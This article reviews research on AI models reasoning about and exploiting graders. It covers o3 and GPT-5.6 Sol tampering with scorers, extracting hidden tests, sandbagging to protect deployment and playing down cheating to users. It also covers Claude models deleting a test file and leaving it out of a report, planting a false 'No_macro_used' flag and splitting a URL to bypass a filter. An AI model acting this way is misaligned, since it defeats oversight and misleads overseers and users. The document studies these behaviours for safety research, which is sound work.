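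### From the late checkpoint to the released model

After this run, OpenAI gave the model alignment training and released it as o3. The share of traces with metagaming changed very differently from one test to another:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging questions | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

On the impossible coding task, the rate hardly changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest how a model could keep the habit of reasoning about the grader through alignment training. It could change its belief about what the grader rewards, for example from finishing the task to being honest. Its answers on the training tasks would improve, but it would still be choosing them to satisfy the grader.

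On the sandbagging questions, metagaming more than doubled, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of attempts. According to Schoen, the model named five or more reasons for its behaviour in 50 or 60% of cases, so the traces did not make its motive obvious. To narrow the reasons down, the researchers had to vary the scenario systematically and compare the model's actions. They found that it underperformed only when its own deployment or capabilities were at stake.

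In the log-falsification test, by contrast, metagaming nearly disappeared, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Alignment training may have taught the model to keep honest logs for good reasons, so that it no longer needed to think about who was scoring it. Or it may have taught the model to stop writing such thoughts down. Counting the model's remarks about scoring can't distinguish these explanations, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to do so.

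## What coding agents write about scorers during evaluations

METR, an outside evaluator, also tested an early version of o3 and the released one. Its tasks cover software development and AI research, and a scorer, the equivalent of a grader in training, marks the agent's work. The score doesn't update the model, so anything an agent writes about a scorer comes from habits it already had or from what it works out during the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mostly of historical interest now, since OpenAI has released several newer models, but the remarks it quotes are unusually specific.

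### Scorers that o3 could read

o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's two suites of tasks. On the other suite, RE-Bench, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of roughly 30% or higher. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the scorer easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), so the visible scorer may explain only part of the gap.

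One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer computed in advance. o3 submitted code that found the scorer's copy of the answer and interfered with the timing. In a comment, it called this an "Ultra-fast solution for the Kaggle scorer" and explained which of the scorer's calls its code would disable. On another task, o3 wrote that its output had the right shape and type "so the static checks pass", and that it had changed how the program compares values to satisfy the remaining check.

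These remarks are as specific as "A table of the first five primes would pass", because they predict that a particular wrong output will get past particular checks. They are also well founded if o3 had read the scoring code, but describing that code is easier than working out what an unseen scorer might miss. The weakness also differs from having too few tests, because these scorers ran the agent's code in a place where that code could tamper with the scoring.

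o3 was sometimes wrong about its environment. On a task about programming contests, it often assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking anyway, because training could have instilled the habit. Its hack counts therefore include some cases in which the model was mistaken about what it could exploit.

METR excluded another task for nearly the opposite reason. The instructions allowed only a small set of operations, but models often used forbidden ones and still got high scores because the scorer was bad at catching them. METR couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting this weakness as a learned strategy or had just forgotten the rule.

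### Did o3's hidden reasoning match its comments?

The remarks above come from code comments and explanations in o3's visible output. METR couldn't normally read o3's reasoning traces, but it got limited access through a pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI ran METR's reward-hacking classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 highest-scoring traces and 10 chosen at random from the rest.

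METR's staff confirmed that the flagged traces contained reasoning about hacking. The traces were terse and often not in full sentences, but the reasoning was very similar to what o3 described in its output. A sample of 25, most of them picked for a high score, can't show how often o3 reasoned about scorers across all 2,752 queries.

METR's counts of hacking are probably too low as well. METR compared its two ways of finding hacks on runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking the runs with suspiciously high scores found three hacks, and a monitoring model found four. Only two were the same, so of the five known hacks, the score check missed two and the monitor missed one.

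### What o3 said about the user's intention

After o3 produced one of its hacking plans, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks matched what the user wanted.

The ten answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise this plan as a departure from the task. They are weaker evidence about what it had in mind when it made the plan, since the question may have prompted it to consider the user's intention for the first time. METR also did not ask what the scorer would fail to notice, and a model could answer "no" while expecting the scorer to catch the departure.

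METR also varied the instructions on an optimisation task, running each version of the prompt 20 times and recording whether o3 described a plan to hack in its first response. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, reprints some of the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs (16 of 20). When the prompt told it to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to hack in 95% (19 of 20). The increase could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't help much.

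In another version, METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that the model could probably tell.

These results make it unlikely that the models simply misunderstood the task. METR also knows of only one case of a human tester doing anything similar, although it paid testers for high scores. But a model could keep hacking because training had made it a strong habit, without any particular belief about what the scorer would miss.

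### Cheating as evaluators define it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an account of cheating in agent evaluations in November 2025. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. This is because if an agent finds the answer to a question meant to test its programming, the score no longer measures programming, whatever the agent believed.

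NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, caught models using search tools to look up answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Users of SWE-bench Verified also found agents reading a repository's history for information about later versions of the code. All of these agents cheated under NIST's definition. But their cheating, like the lookups that Xiaomi found in its training runs, doesn't show that they had thought about a scorer.

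ImpossibleBench (2025), by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, leaves less room for innocent explanations. Its tests contradict the specification, so any program that passes has violated the specification. In the prime-number example, the instructions would stay the same, but one test would require the function to classify 9 as prime, so a correct function would fail. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases on such benchmarks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

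Even here, a model can pass without meaning to cheat. It might carelessly write a function that accepts 2 and every odd number above it, which would treat 9 as prime and pass all five tests. Or it might notice the contradiction and sincerely conclude that the tests are right and the instructions are out of date. The trace helps distinguish these cases from deliberate cheating.

A model that writes "this test is wrong, but I need to pass it" has identified an error in the test, not a limit on what the grader can verify. The grader does check the number 9, but it checks for the wrong answer. Similarly, the COBALT model rejected 2 as a prime to match its feedback. A high rate of cheating on ImpossibleBench therefore suggests that models will follow a grader against their instructions, but it doesn't measure how well they can identify what a grader leaves unchecked.

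### From 11.3 hours to more than 270

A year after its report on o3, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, this time with access to the model's raw reasoning. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

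METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure. But Sol cheated so often on these tasks that the estimate depended heavily on this choice:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
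|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person about 20 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success but 30% if it counts as failure, which would probably put the estimated horizon below 20 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 60%, but from only five attempts. In Sol's case, discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate is extremely uncertain.

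METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged, partly from other benchmark results, that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. The 270-hour figure is therefore not a reliable measure of Sol's true ability with the rules relaxed, and may depend more on how many weaknesses the tasks had.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect these rates. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

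An agent that tries to expose hidden tests presumably knows that they exist and that it doesn't know what they contain. A model that writes "They only try small numbers", by contrast, claims to know already. If the agent succeeds in exposing the tests, its later remarks about them could be accurate because it has seen them. A reader who saw only a late part of the trace might wrongly credit the model with insight.

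METR prints none of Sol's reasoning and reports only that it observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". That description could cover anything from suspecting a test to identifying a gap in one. The evaluation therefore gives strong evidence that Sol cheated, but much vaguer evidence of what it wrote about its scorers.

### Candid in the reasoning, less so to the user

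OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol's reasoning more directly, in a summary of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In a test called ImpossibleMLEBench, AISI told models to aim for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks, to see what they would do with a strong incentive to cheat.

Sol showed signs of anticipating how someone might monitor it, and in some cases it seemed to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its reasoning, it also described some of its strategies as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out when it summarised its solution for the user.

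This is one of the more relevant findings so far, because a model needs some idea of what a check would and wouldn't catch in order to avoid it. But the checks Sol expected may not have existed. OpenAI doesn't quote these traces or say how many there were, so readers can't compare Sol's expectations with what AISI was actually checking.

Unequal access to reasoning traces may also skew the comparison with GPT-5.5. In a separate set of alignment tests, AISI had full access to Sol's reasoning but not to that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, and OpenAI warns against relying on comparisons that depend on traces. If access differed in the same way on ImpossibleMLEBench, Sol could seem more calculating partly because AISI saw more of its reasoning.

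Sol's reasoning included some admissions that were missing from its summaries. In METR's small sample from o3, by contrast, the reasoning and messages agreed closely. METR warned in 2025 that penalising visible hacks could teach models to hide them, and in 2026 it praised OpenAI for not training against the reasoning. It also said it could become more worried if later models showed fewer such problems, since they might have learned to evade detection.

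OpenAI has a simpler explanation for the cheating itself. It believes that training Sol to follow instructions and persist may lead it to keep pursuing a task by methods the evaluation doesn't allow. On this view, Sol might cheat even if it has no opinion about the scorer. Sol's rate of cheating also wasn't higher in every evaluation. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

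In a case from inside OpenAI, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that it hadn't been. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script assigned the known target value instead of computing it. OpenAI published its monitor's summary, which shows that the claim was false but not whether Sol expected anyone to check it.

### How often Sol wrote about grading

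OpenAI also measured metagaming directly by having GPT-5.4 Thinking read Sol's traces. At the same reasoning effort, Sol metagamed somewhat more than GPT-5.5 across a set of evaluations. The rate varied significantly between evaluations and was among the highest on impossible coding tasks. Similar tasks also led the o3 checkpoints to reason this way.

OpenAI estimated how often Sol metagames in ordinary use by having it write the next turn in past conversations from ChatGPT and from its staff's coding work. Metagaming was very rare in these turns, so a model that often discusses grading on an impossible task may almost never do so with a user. During training, the rate of metagaming varied a lot between datasets but rose slightly overall.

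OpenAI also asked the monitoring model to judge whether the metagaming undermined each evaluation. Its example of harmless metagaming is a model that reasons about unit tests, which may exist, when the evaluation measures whether it can write in capital letters. OpenAI notes that this judgement relies on interpreting the trace and does not establish what caused the behaviour.

Apollo Research found misunderstandings of this kind in its own tests of Sol. When Sol seemed to recognise an evaluation, it often misread the purpose. On one test of deliberate underperformance, it was completely wrong in about 70% of samples. Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI points out that Sol could have been less aware of being evaluated or just less open about it.

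Sol's traces were less revealing than GPT-5.5's in another respect. OpenAI tested whether a monitor could predict, from the reasoning alone, that a model would mislead the user after its tools failed or its coding task proved impossible. The monitor missed more cases with Sol than with GPT-5.5. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable but often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be transparent. Its final answer could then present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often wrote explicitly that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

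So a model can write more about grading in general while writing less about the moment when it misleads someone. Counting its remarks about graders wouldn't show this, because a trace full of speculation about hidden tests and a trace with a plain admission would each count once.

Agents can also think too little about hidden tests. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 long programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 dependent steps. Many steps included public checks that the agent could run, but in most tasks the scorer used its own hidden cases. The best model completed the whole task in only 18.5% of attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. These agents were overconfident about their work but made no claim about what the scorer would miss, and the scorer caught the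 failures.

### Science questions with only the final answer graded

Outside coding, graders often check even less of the work. Many science benchmarks compare only the final answer with a key, so a correct guess scores as well as a derivation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models benefit from this, deliberately or not. They use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model gets the right answer but replaces the essential step with guessing, searching or an unsupported formula.

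The study collected 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three models then judged how each solution had reached its answer, without seeing the answer key. No model judged its own work. Experts with doctorates had labelled 300 solutions for comparison.

The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Among answers that the usual grading would mark correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest flagged share, at 8.2%. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weaker reference, had the highest, at 44.1%.

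The judges agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. They missed 40 of the hacks that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 32 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for a similar mix of solutions, but where hacks are rarer, wrongly flagged solutions could equal or outnumber missed hacks.

Some of the cases are also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size, tested the numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. The researchers call this a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory, which the problem was supposed to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer correct.

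Ren and colleagues don't report how often the models disclosed their shortcuts, but in several of the solutions they quote, the models were quite open about them. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before proposing and checking an answer. Another, stuck on a physics problem about a hanging elastic rope, wrote, "Given time constraints, let's recall known fact", and gave the shape from memory.

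Other solutions hid the gap. In one, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. An automatic judge accepted the claim, and an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic. The written solution doesn't show whether the model expected nobody to repeat the check or wrongly believed that it had done one.

None of the quoted passages mentions the grader. A model that writes "I will bet" is admitting to a guess, but not saying that only the final answer counts. The standard prompt didn't state this either, and it asked for full reasoning. The judges saw only the written solutions, so they would have missed any remarks about the grader in hidden reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence that benchmark grading has a limit and that models benefit from it, but it provides very little evidence about whether the models knew this.

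The researchers also tried prompts that discourage shortcuts. One told the models that the grading would depend on how they obtained the answer, and the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 12.6%. Another listed forbidden shortcuts without describing how the grading worked, and the share fell slightly further, to 10.5%. Both prompts let models say they couldn't solve a problem rigorously, which they did on about 13% of problems. Telling models that their method would be graded helped no more than a plain prohibition, which suggests they may not have been taking shortcuts mainly because they believed nobody would grade it.

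## Grader awareness that appears in activations but not in the text

A model could notice a gap in its grader and exploit it without mentioning it in the reasoning trace. Neither counting remarks about the grader nor reading the trace carefully would then reveal that awareness. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for such awareness in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word).

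### Turning an activation into words

Suppose a model is writing the prime-number function and has just begun its table of the first five primes. At that token, each layer produces a long list of numbers that affects what the model writes next but means nothing to a human reader. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes one of these lists and writes a short description of it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they trained verbalizers for several Claude models. They made two copies of the model they wanted to study and trained the copies together:

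1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation takes the place of one token in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the snippets and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers.
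4. The closer the reconstruction is, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor also learns from its error.

If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, the verbalizer's basic reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

the negative of the squared distance between the two lists. The researchers report overall quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their verbalizers reached 0.6 to 0.8. In a plain-language account of the method, Anthropic says that the early descriptions aren't insightful but become more informative as the reconstructions improve.

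The verbalizer also has a grader, which checks whether a description helps to rebuild the activation but not whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write the summaries by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in the text. They admit that this instruction is leading and introduces unknown biases. They also tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

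### What a description can get wrong

Descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

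Verbalizers get specific details wrong more often than general themes, and a claim about what a grader can't verify is a detail. "Someone will grade this code" is a theme, while "the grader only tries small numbers" is a specific claim. A description could be right that the model's activations represent a grader but contain made-up details about what the grader checks.

The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text that the model was reading. They can't check claims about the model's thinking in the same way. In one conversation, Claude Mythos 5 had instructions to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after a single tool call. The verbalizer's descriptions of its final message mentioned an exhausted token budget, although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because it mistakenly associated its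 situation with running out of tokens. But the verbalizer could also have made up the exhausted budget.

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so its descriptions might include its own inferences. If an activation represents only "code with an odd list of restrictions", the verbalizer might add that this is a graded exercise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

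One model in the study certainly had knowledge of its grader. Other researchers had trained this model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the learned graders that score a chatbot's answers in training. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

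Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an automated investigator access to this model and a verbalizer. In a typical successful investigation, the investigator got the model to produce, for example, a recipe with chocolate in it, and found descriptions that labelled this as a known bias of reward models. The researchers hadn't trained the verbalizer on the invented documents.

This is good evidence that a verbalizer can reveal something a model has learned about its grader but doesn't mention. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the biases and could have drawn on that as well as on the activation. Verbalizers that read a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so a lack of grader-related descriptions doesn't show that a model has no knowledge of its grader.

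Another experiment tested whether descriptions capture something that affects the model's answers. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt specified a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at one token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

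The researchers hadn't changed the word "odd" or "even", so the descriptions seem to have captured the model's view of what would earn a reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also stated the reward rule, so the model didn't have to work out anything about its grader.

### From descriptions to a rate

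Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A judging model read the descriptions of these tokens, and one description that showed awareness was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97% of them.

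This figure shows that the judge reads descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are accurate. It also covers evaluation awareness rather than grader awareness, and a judge could be better at recognising "this is a safety test" than "a grader will read my summary", or the reverse.

Flagging a transcript on the basis of a single description can greatly magnify small errors. If a verbalizer invents a mention of grading at 1% of tokens, at random, the chance that at least one of 50 descriptions includes one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 5%. The actual error rate for evaluation awareness may be fairly low, since the method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

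The method can also miss grader awareness. If a model thinks about its grader at only 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time. This seems to have happened on a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail. The method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The written remarks were a small part of a long response, and even the tokens next to them produced descriptions that didn't mention a test.

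Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using these rates to compare conditions rather than as absolute measurements. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time.

### Two training episodes from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading but the model's text did not. Anthropic calls this phenomenon rare.

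In the first case, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts, but it used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called "No_macro_used", set it to True, and did nothing else with it. Descriptions of these tokens included "compliance marker" and "possibly to cheat detection".

The model's action supports these descriptions. The variable does nothing in the program and contains a false claim, so its most likely purpose is to mislead someone or something that reads the code. It is like the comment "works for every prime up to 10,000" above a table of only the first five primes. Such a comment could help only if the grader reads claims about the code without testing them.

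The descriptions also indicate that the model had a grader in mind, not just a user. This theme recurred across several tokens, so it is fairly credible. According to one more specific description, the grader probably checks restrictions on Open XML, a file format for documents. According to another, it checks the state of the files. Anthropic doesn't report what the grader actually checked. The model may have guessed right or wrong, or the verbalizer may have invented these details.

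In the second episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one and that the file was redundant. It later reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

The model's text never mentioned grading, but the descriptions of its activations involved a grader on about 10% of the tokens. Just after the model deleted tests, these descriptions included a worry about being penalised for it and the phrase "grading will check this".

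The system prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the model didn't need to infer that a grader existed, and the verbalizer could have picked up the theme from the prompt. The possible penalty for deleting tests goes beyond what the prompt said. But if the verbalizer's description is accurate, the model was expecting a check, which is nearly the opposite of thinking that "nobody is going to read the code". The model may have left the deletion out of its report because it hoped no one would notice, or just because it was summarising the five tests it had to fix.

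Anthropic also examined the second episode with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few items from a fixed list of learned features. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the file, and other features suggested that it understood the action might be illegal or harmful. No feature indicated awareness of a grader.

Anthropic is still inclined to trust the verbalizer, because it mentioned grading at so many tokens (10%). Anthropic suspects that its sparse autoencoders are too limited, perhaps too small, to have learned a feature for grader awareness. This is plausible, but the 10% is weaker evidence than it would be if the tokens were independent. They all come from one conversation about tests and rewards, so a verbalizer that tends to mention grading in such conversations could make the same mistake repeatedly.

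Anthropic also didn't test whether these internal states affected what the model did in either episode. The model might have deleted the file only because it was in the way, while representing that someone would grade the result.

In a third episode from the same card, the written reasoning and the activations agree. The model accidentally came across the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted this answer and deliberately widened the uncertainty range around it, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The verbalizer's descriptions at this point referred to avoiding suspicion, and so did a sparse autoencoder feature. The written reasoning alone is enough to show that the model was thinking about what a reader might suspect. The two episodes about grading contain no such passage, so the case for grader awareness in them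 depends much more on the verbalizer.

### Measuring grader awareness across training

Two months later, Anthropic published a broader measurement in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It grouped many coding environments used in training by their risk of "grader hacking", meaning the exploitation of a grader that is itself a model. It judged this risk from factors such as each environment's prompts and objectives. The measurements come from a version of Mythos 5 that differs in important ways from the final model.

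As in the earlier work on evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each episode, and a model judged whether the descriptions showed grader awareness. A second judge then read any descriptions flagged as positive, the nearby text and a summary of the episode and its environment. It decided whether the episode really contained unwritten grader awareness and, if so, whether this was nominal or exploitative.

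An episode counts as exploitative, not just nominal, if the descriptions indicate that the model is explicitly considering how the grader will interpret its actions. This criterion is fairly easy to meet. A model that thinks "the grader may find this function name unclear, so I'll choose a better one" could meet it, even though the change also helps the user. Neither category requires the model to identify anything that the grader can't check.

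Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. The model almost never put this awareness into words. Anthropic charts the rates but doesn't state them in the text.

The contrast between environments is informative even without exact rates, because the rates should be similar in both groups if the verbalizer added "this is graded" to every description of code. But the second judge's summary of the environment could have influenced its decisions. For example, if the summary described a model that grades communication style, the judge might be more likely to classify an ambiguous description as grader awareness.

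Anthropic therefore checked the result with a method that doesn't use descriptions. The researchers recorded the model's activation at the end of a plain prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and at the end of several variants. One variant added that this was a training episode and that someone would grade the code on its correctness. Another added that the assistant was using a style that exploited a judging model. Subtracting the plain activation from each variant gives a direction v associated with the added idea. For each of the 50 sampled activations h, they then calculated

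s = cos(h − h̄, v),

where h̄ is the average activation. The score s ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when h differs from the average in the same direction as v.

The scores were higher in high-risk environments than in low-risk ones. Among high-risk episodes, they were also higher in those that the verbalizer method had classified as grader-aware. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the verbalizer. But all the variants mention a training episode, so a high score may partly reflect that the activation is related to training. The scores don't show that the model knew what any particular grader would miss. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders again, and again found no grader awareness with them.

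### The rise during training

Anthropic also compared snapshots of the model from different stages of training. In high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both increased, with a larger rise in nominal awareness. A monitor also found more references in the written reasoning to guidelines or instructions that didn't exist in the task, which could indicate that the model was imagining a grader's criteria.

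The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer method did. The monitor's criterion was narrower, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much the model left unsaid. For example, a model that wrote "there will be tests" would show nominal awareness without referring to an imaginary instruction.

The written measure also rose, which supports the finding. A verbalizer trained on one version of a model may describe other versions less accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that verbalizers seem to transfer well between versions but that they didn't study this carefully. Changes in accuracy could distort a trend based only on the verbalizer's descriptions, but they couldn't affect a monitor that reads text. The finding also fits OpenAI's o3 run, in which written reasoning about graders increased during training.

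An increase in measured awareness doesn't necessarily mean that the model's awareness is more accurate, though. The monitor counts references to instructions that aren't there, so the model could have been making more false guesses about what its grader would reward. It could also have learned to recognise the style of certain training tasks without learning how they were scored.

Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. During most of the later stages of training, it ran probes (simple detectors that read activations) on every transcript to look for signs of reward hacking and other problems. It never used the probe scores as a training signal, which matters because training a model to lower those scores might teach it to represent the same thoughts in a less detectable form.

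### Two cases in which the action says more

Some episodes from the same card come closer to showing knowledge of a particular gap. In one, a coding agent worked in a repository whose history contained the reference solution. Nothing in the task forbade looking at it. In its reasoning, the agent recognised that the task was graded and acknowledged the reference, but justified following it as ordinary engineering. Its final report didn't mention the reference.

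At the token where the model gave this justification, the verbalizer's description referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". If this description is right, the model was thinking about how its work would look as well as whether it would pass. The written reasoning had already mentioned the grading, so the description adds only the suggestion that the justification was insincere. That is hard to verify, because matching a reference can also be good engineering.

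The other case involves a security filter instead of a grader. Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it was just checking whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into pieces for its program to join, so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The descriptions called this a trick to bypass the filter.

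This case is more convincing, because breaking up the address makes little sense unless the model expected the filter to miss the pieces. The verbalizer's descriptions agree with the code, but a reader could have inferred that expectation from the code without them. Only a reader who relied on the written explanation alone would have missed it.

### Suppressing grader awareness

Anthropic tried to suppress grader awareness to find out whether it affects behaviour. The researchers again compared activations at the end of the plain prompt with those at the end of three variants. The first variant described the assistant as being in a training environment where it would be graded. The second described it as exploiting its judge, and the third as using a style that explicitly exploited a judging model.

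They then steered the model away from each idea by adjusting its activations at every layer while it worked on a random sample of high-risk tasks. They kept the adjustment small enough to have a negligible effect on general output quality. As a control, they used the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

They measured how often the model did three things when presenting its work:

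- It described minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling".
- It declared that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common when the researchers suppressed grader awareness. The model's reward for its behaviour on these tasks also fell, most of all with the most specific of the three directions. The researchers noticed little change in the content of the solutions or in how the model implemented them, but they didn't measure this.

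The fall in reward suggests that the graders favoured this style of presentation. For example, a model might end its work on the prime-number function with "I followed your instructions exactly and considered every edge case". A judging model that doesn't run the code on many numbers might give credit for this claim even if it is false. Grader awareness could then increase the reward without improving the program.

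Still, the model may not have reasoned that the judge couldn't verify such claims. Training might instead have taught it to write more reassuring summaries on tasks that resemble those where such summaries scored well. The steering experiment would give much the same result in either case. It also used directions from the contrasting prompts, not the verbalizer's descriptions, so it supports the idea that something like grader awareness affects style but doesn't confirm any particular description.

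The directions may also represent training and style, because all three variants mention training and the third mentions style. Suppressing the directions could therefore make the model act less as it does in training or pay less attention to style in general. The train sentences control for the effects of steering itself, but not for this possibility. A closer control might compare "in a training episode and will be graded" with "in a training episode and will not be graded".

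Anthropic found no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness. It didn't try strengthening grader awareness to see whether hacking increased, although it describes that experiment as the direct test of whether such awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit its success criteria. It had also found less grader awareness when its own staff used the model than in the high-risk training tasks, so behaviour that depends on this awareness might not carry over fully to ordinary work.

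### Which figures are comparable

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported preliminary evidence of grader awareness that the model did not put in writing. According to a news summary of the card, the model's activations showed such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. Anthropic says the model's tendency to reason about grading seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly, but considers it a trend worth watching.

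This 5% is a single rate for sampled training episodes, so it can't be compared directly with the Mythos 5 results, which Anthropic reports separately for high-risk and low-risk coding environments. If a hypothetical model had a rate of 20% in high-risk environments and 1% in low-risk ones, and a fifth of its training episodes came from the high-risk group, its overall rate would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%.

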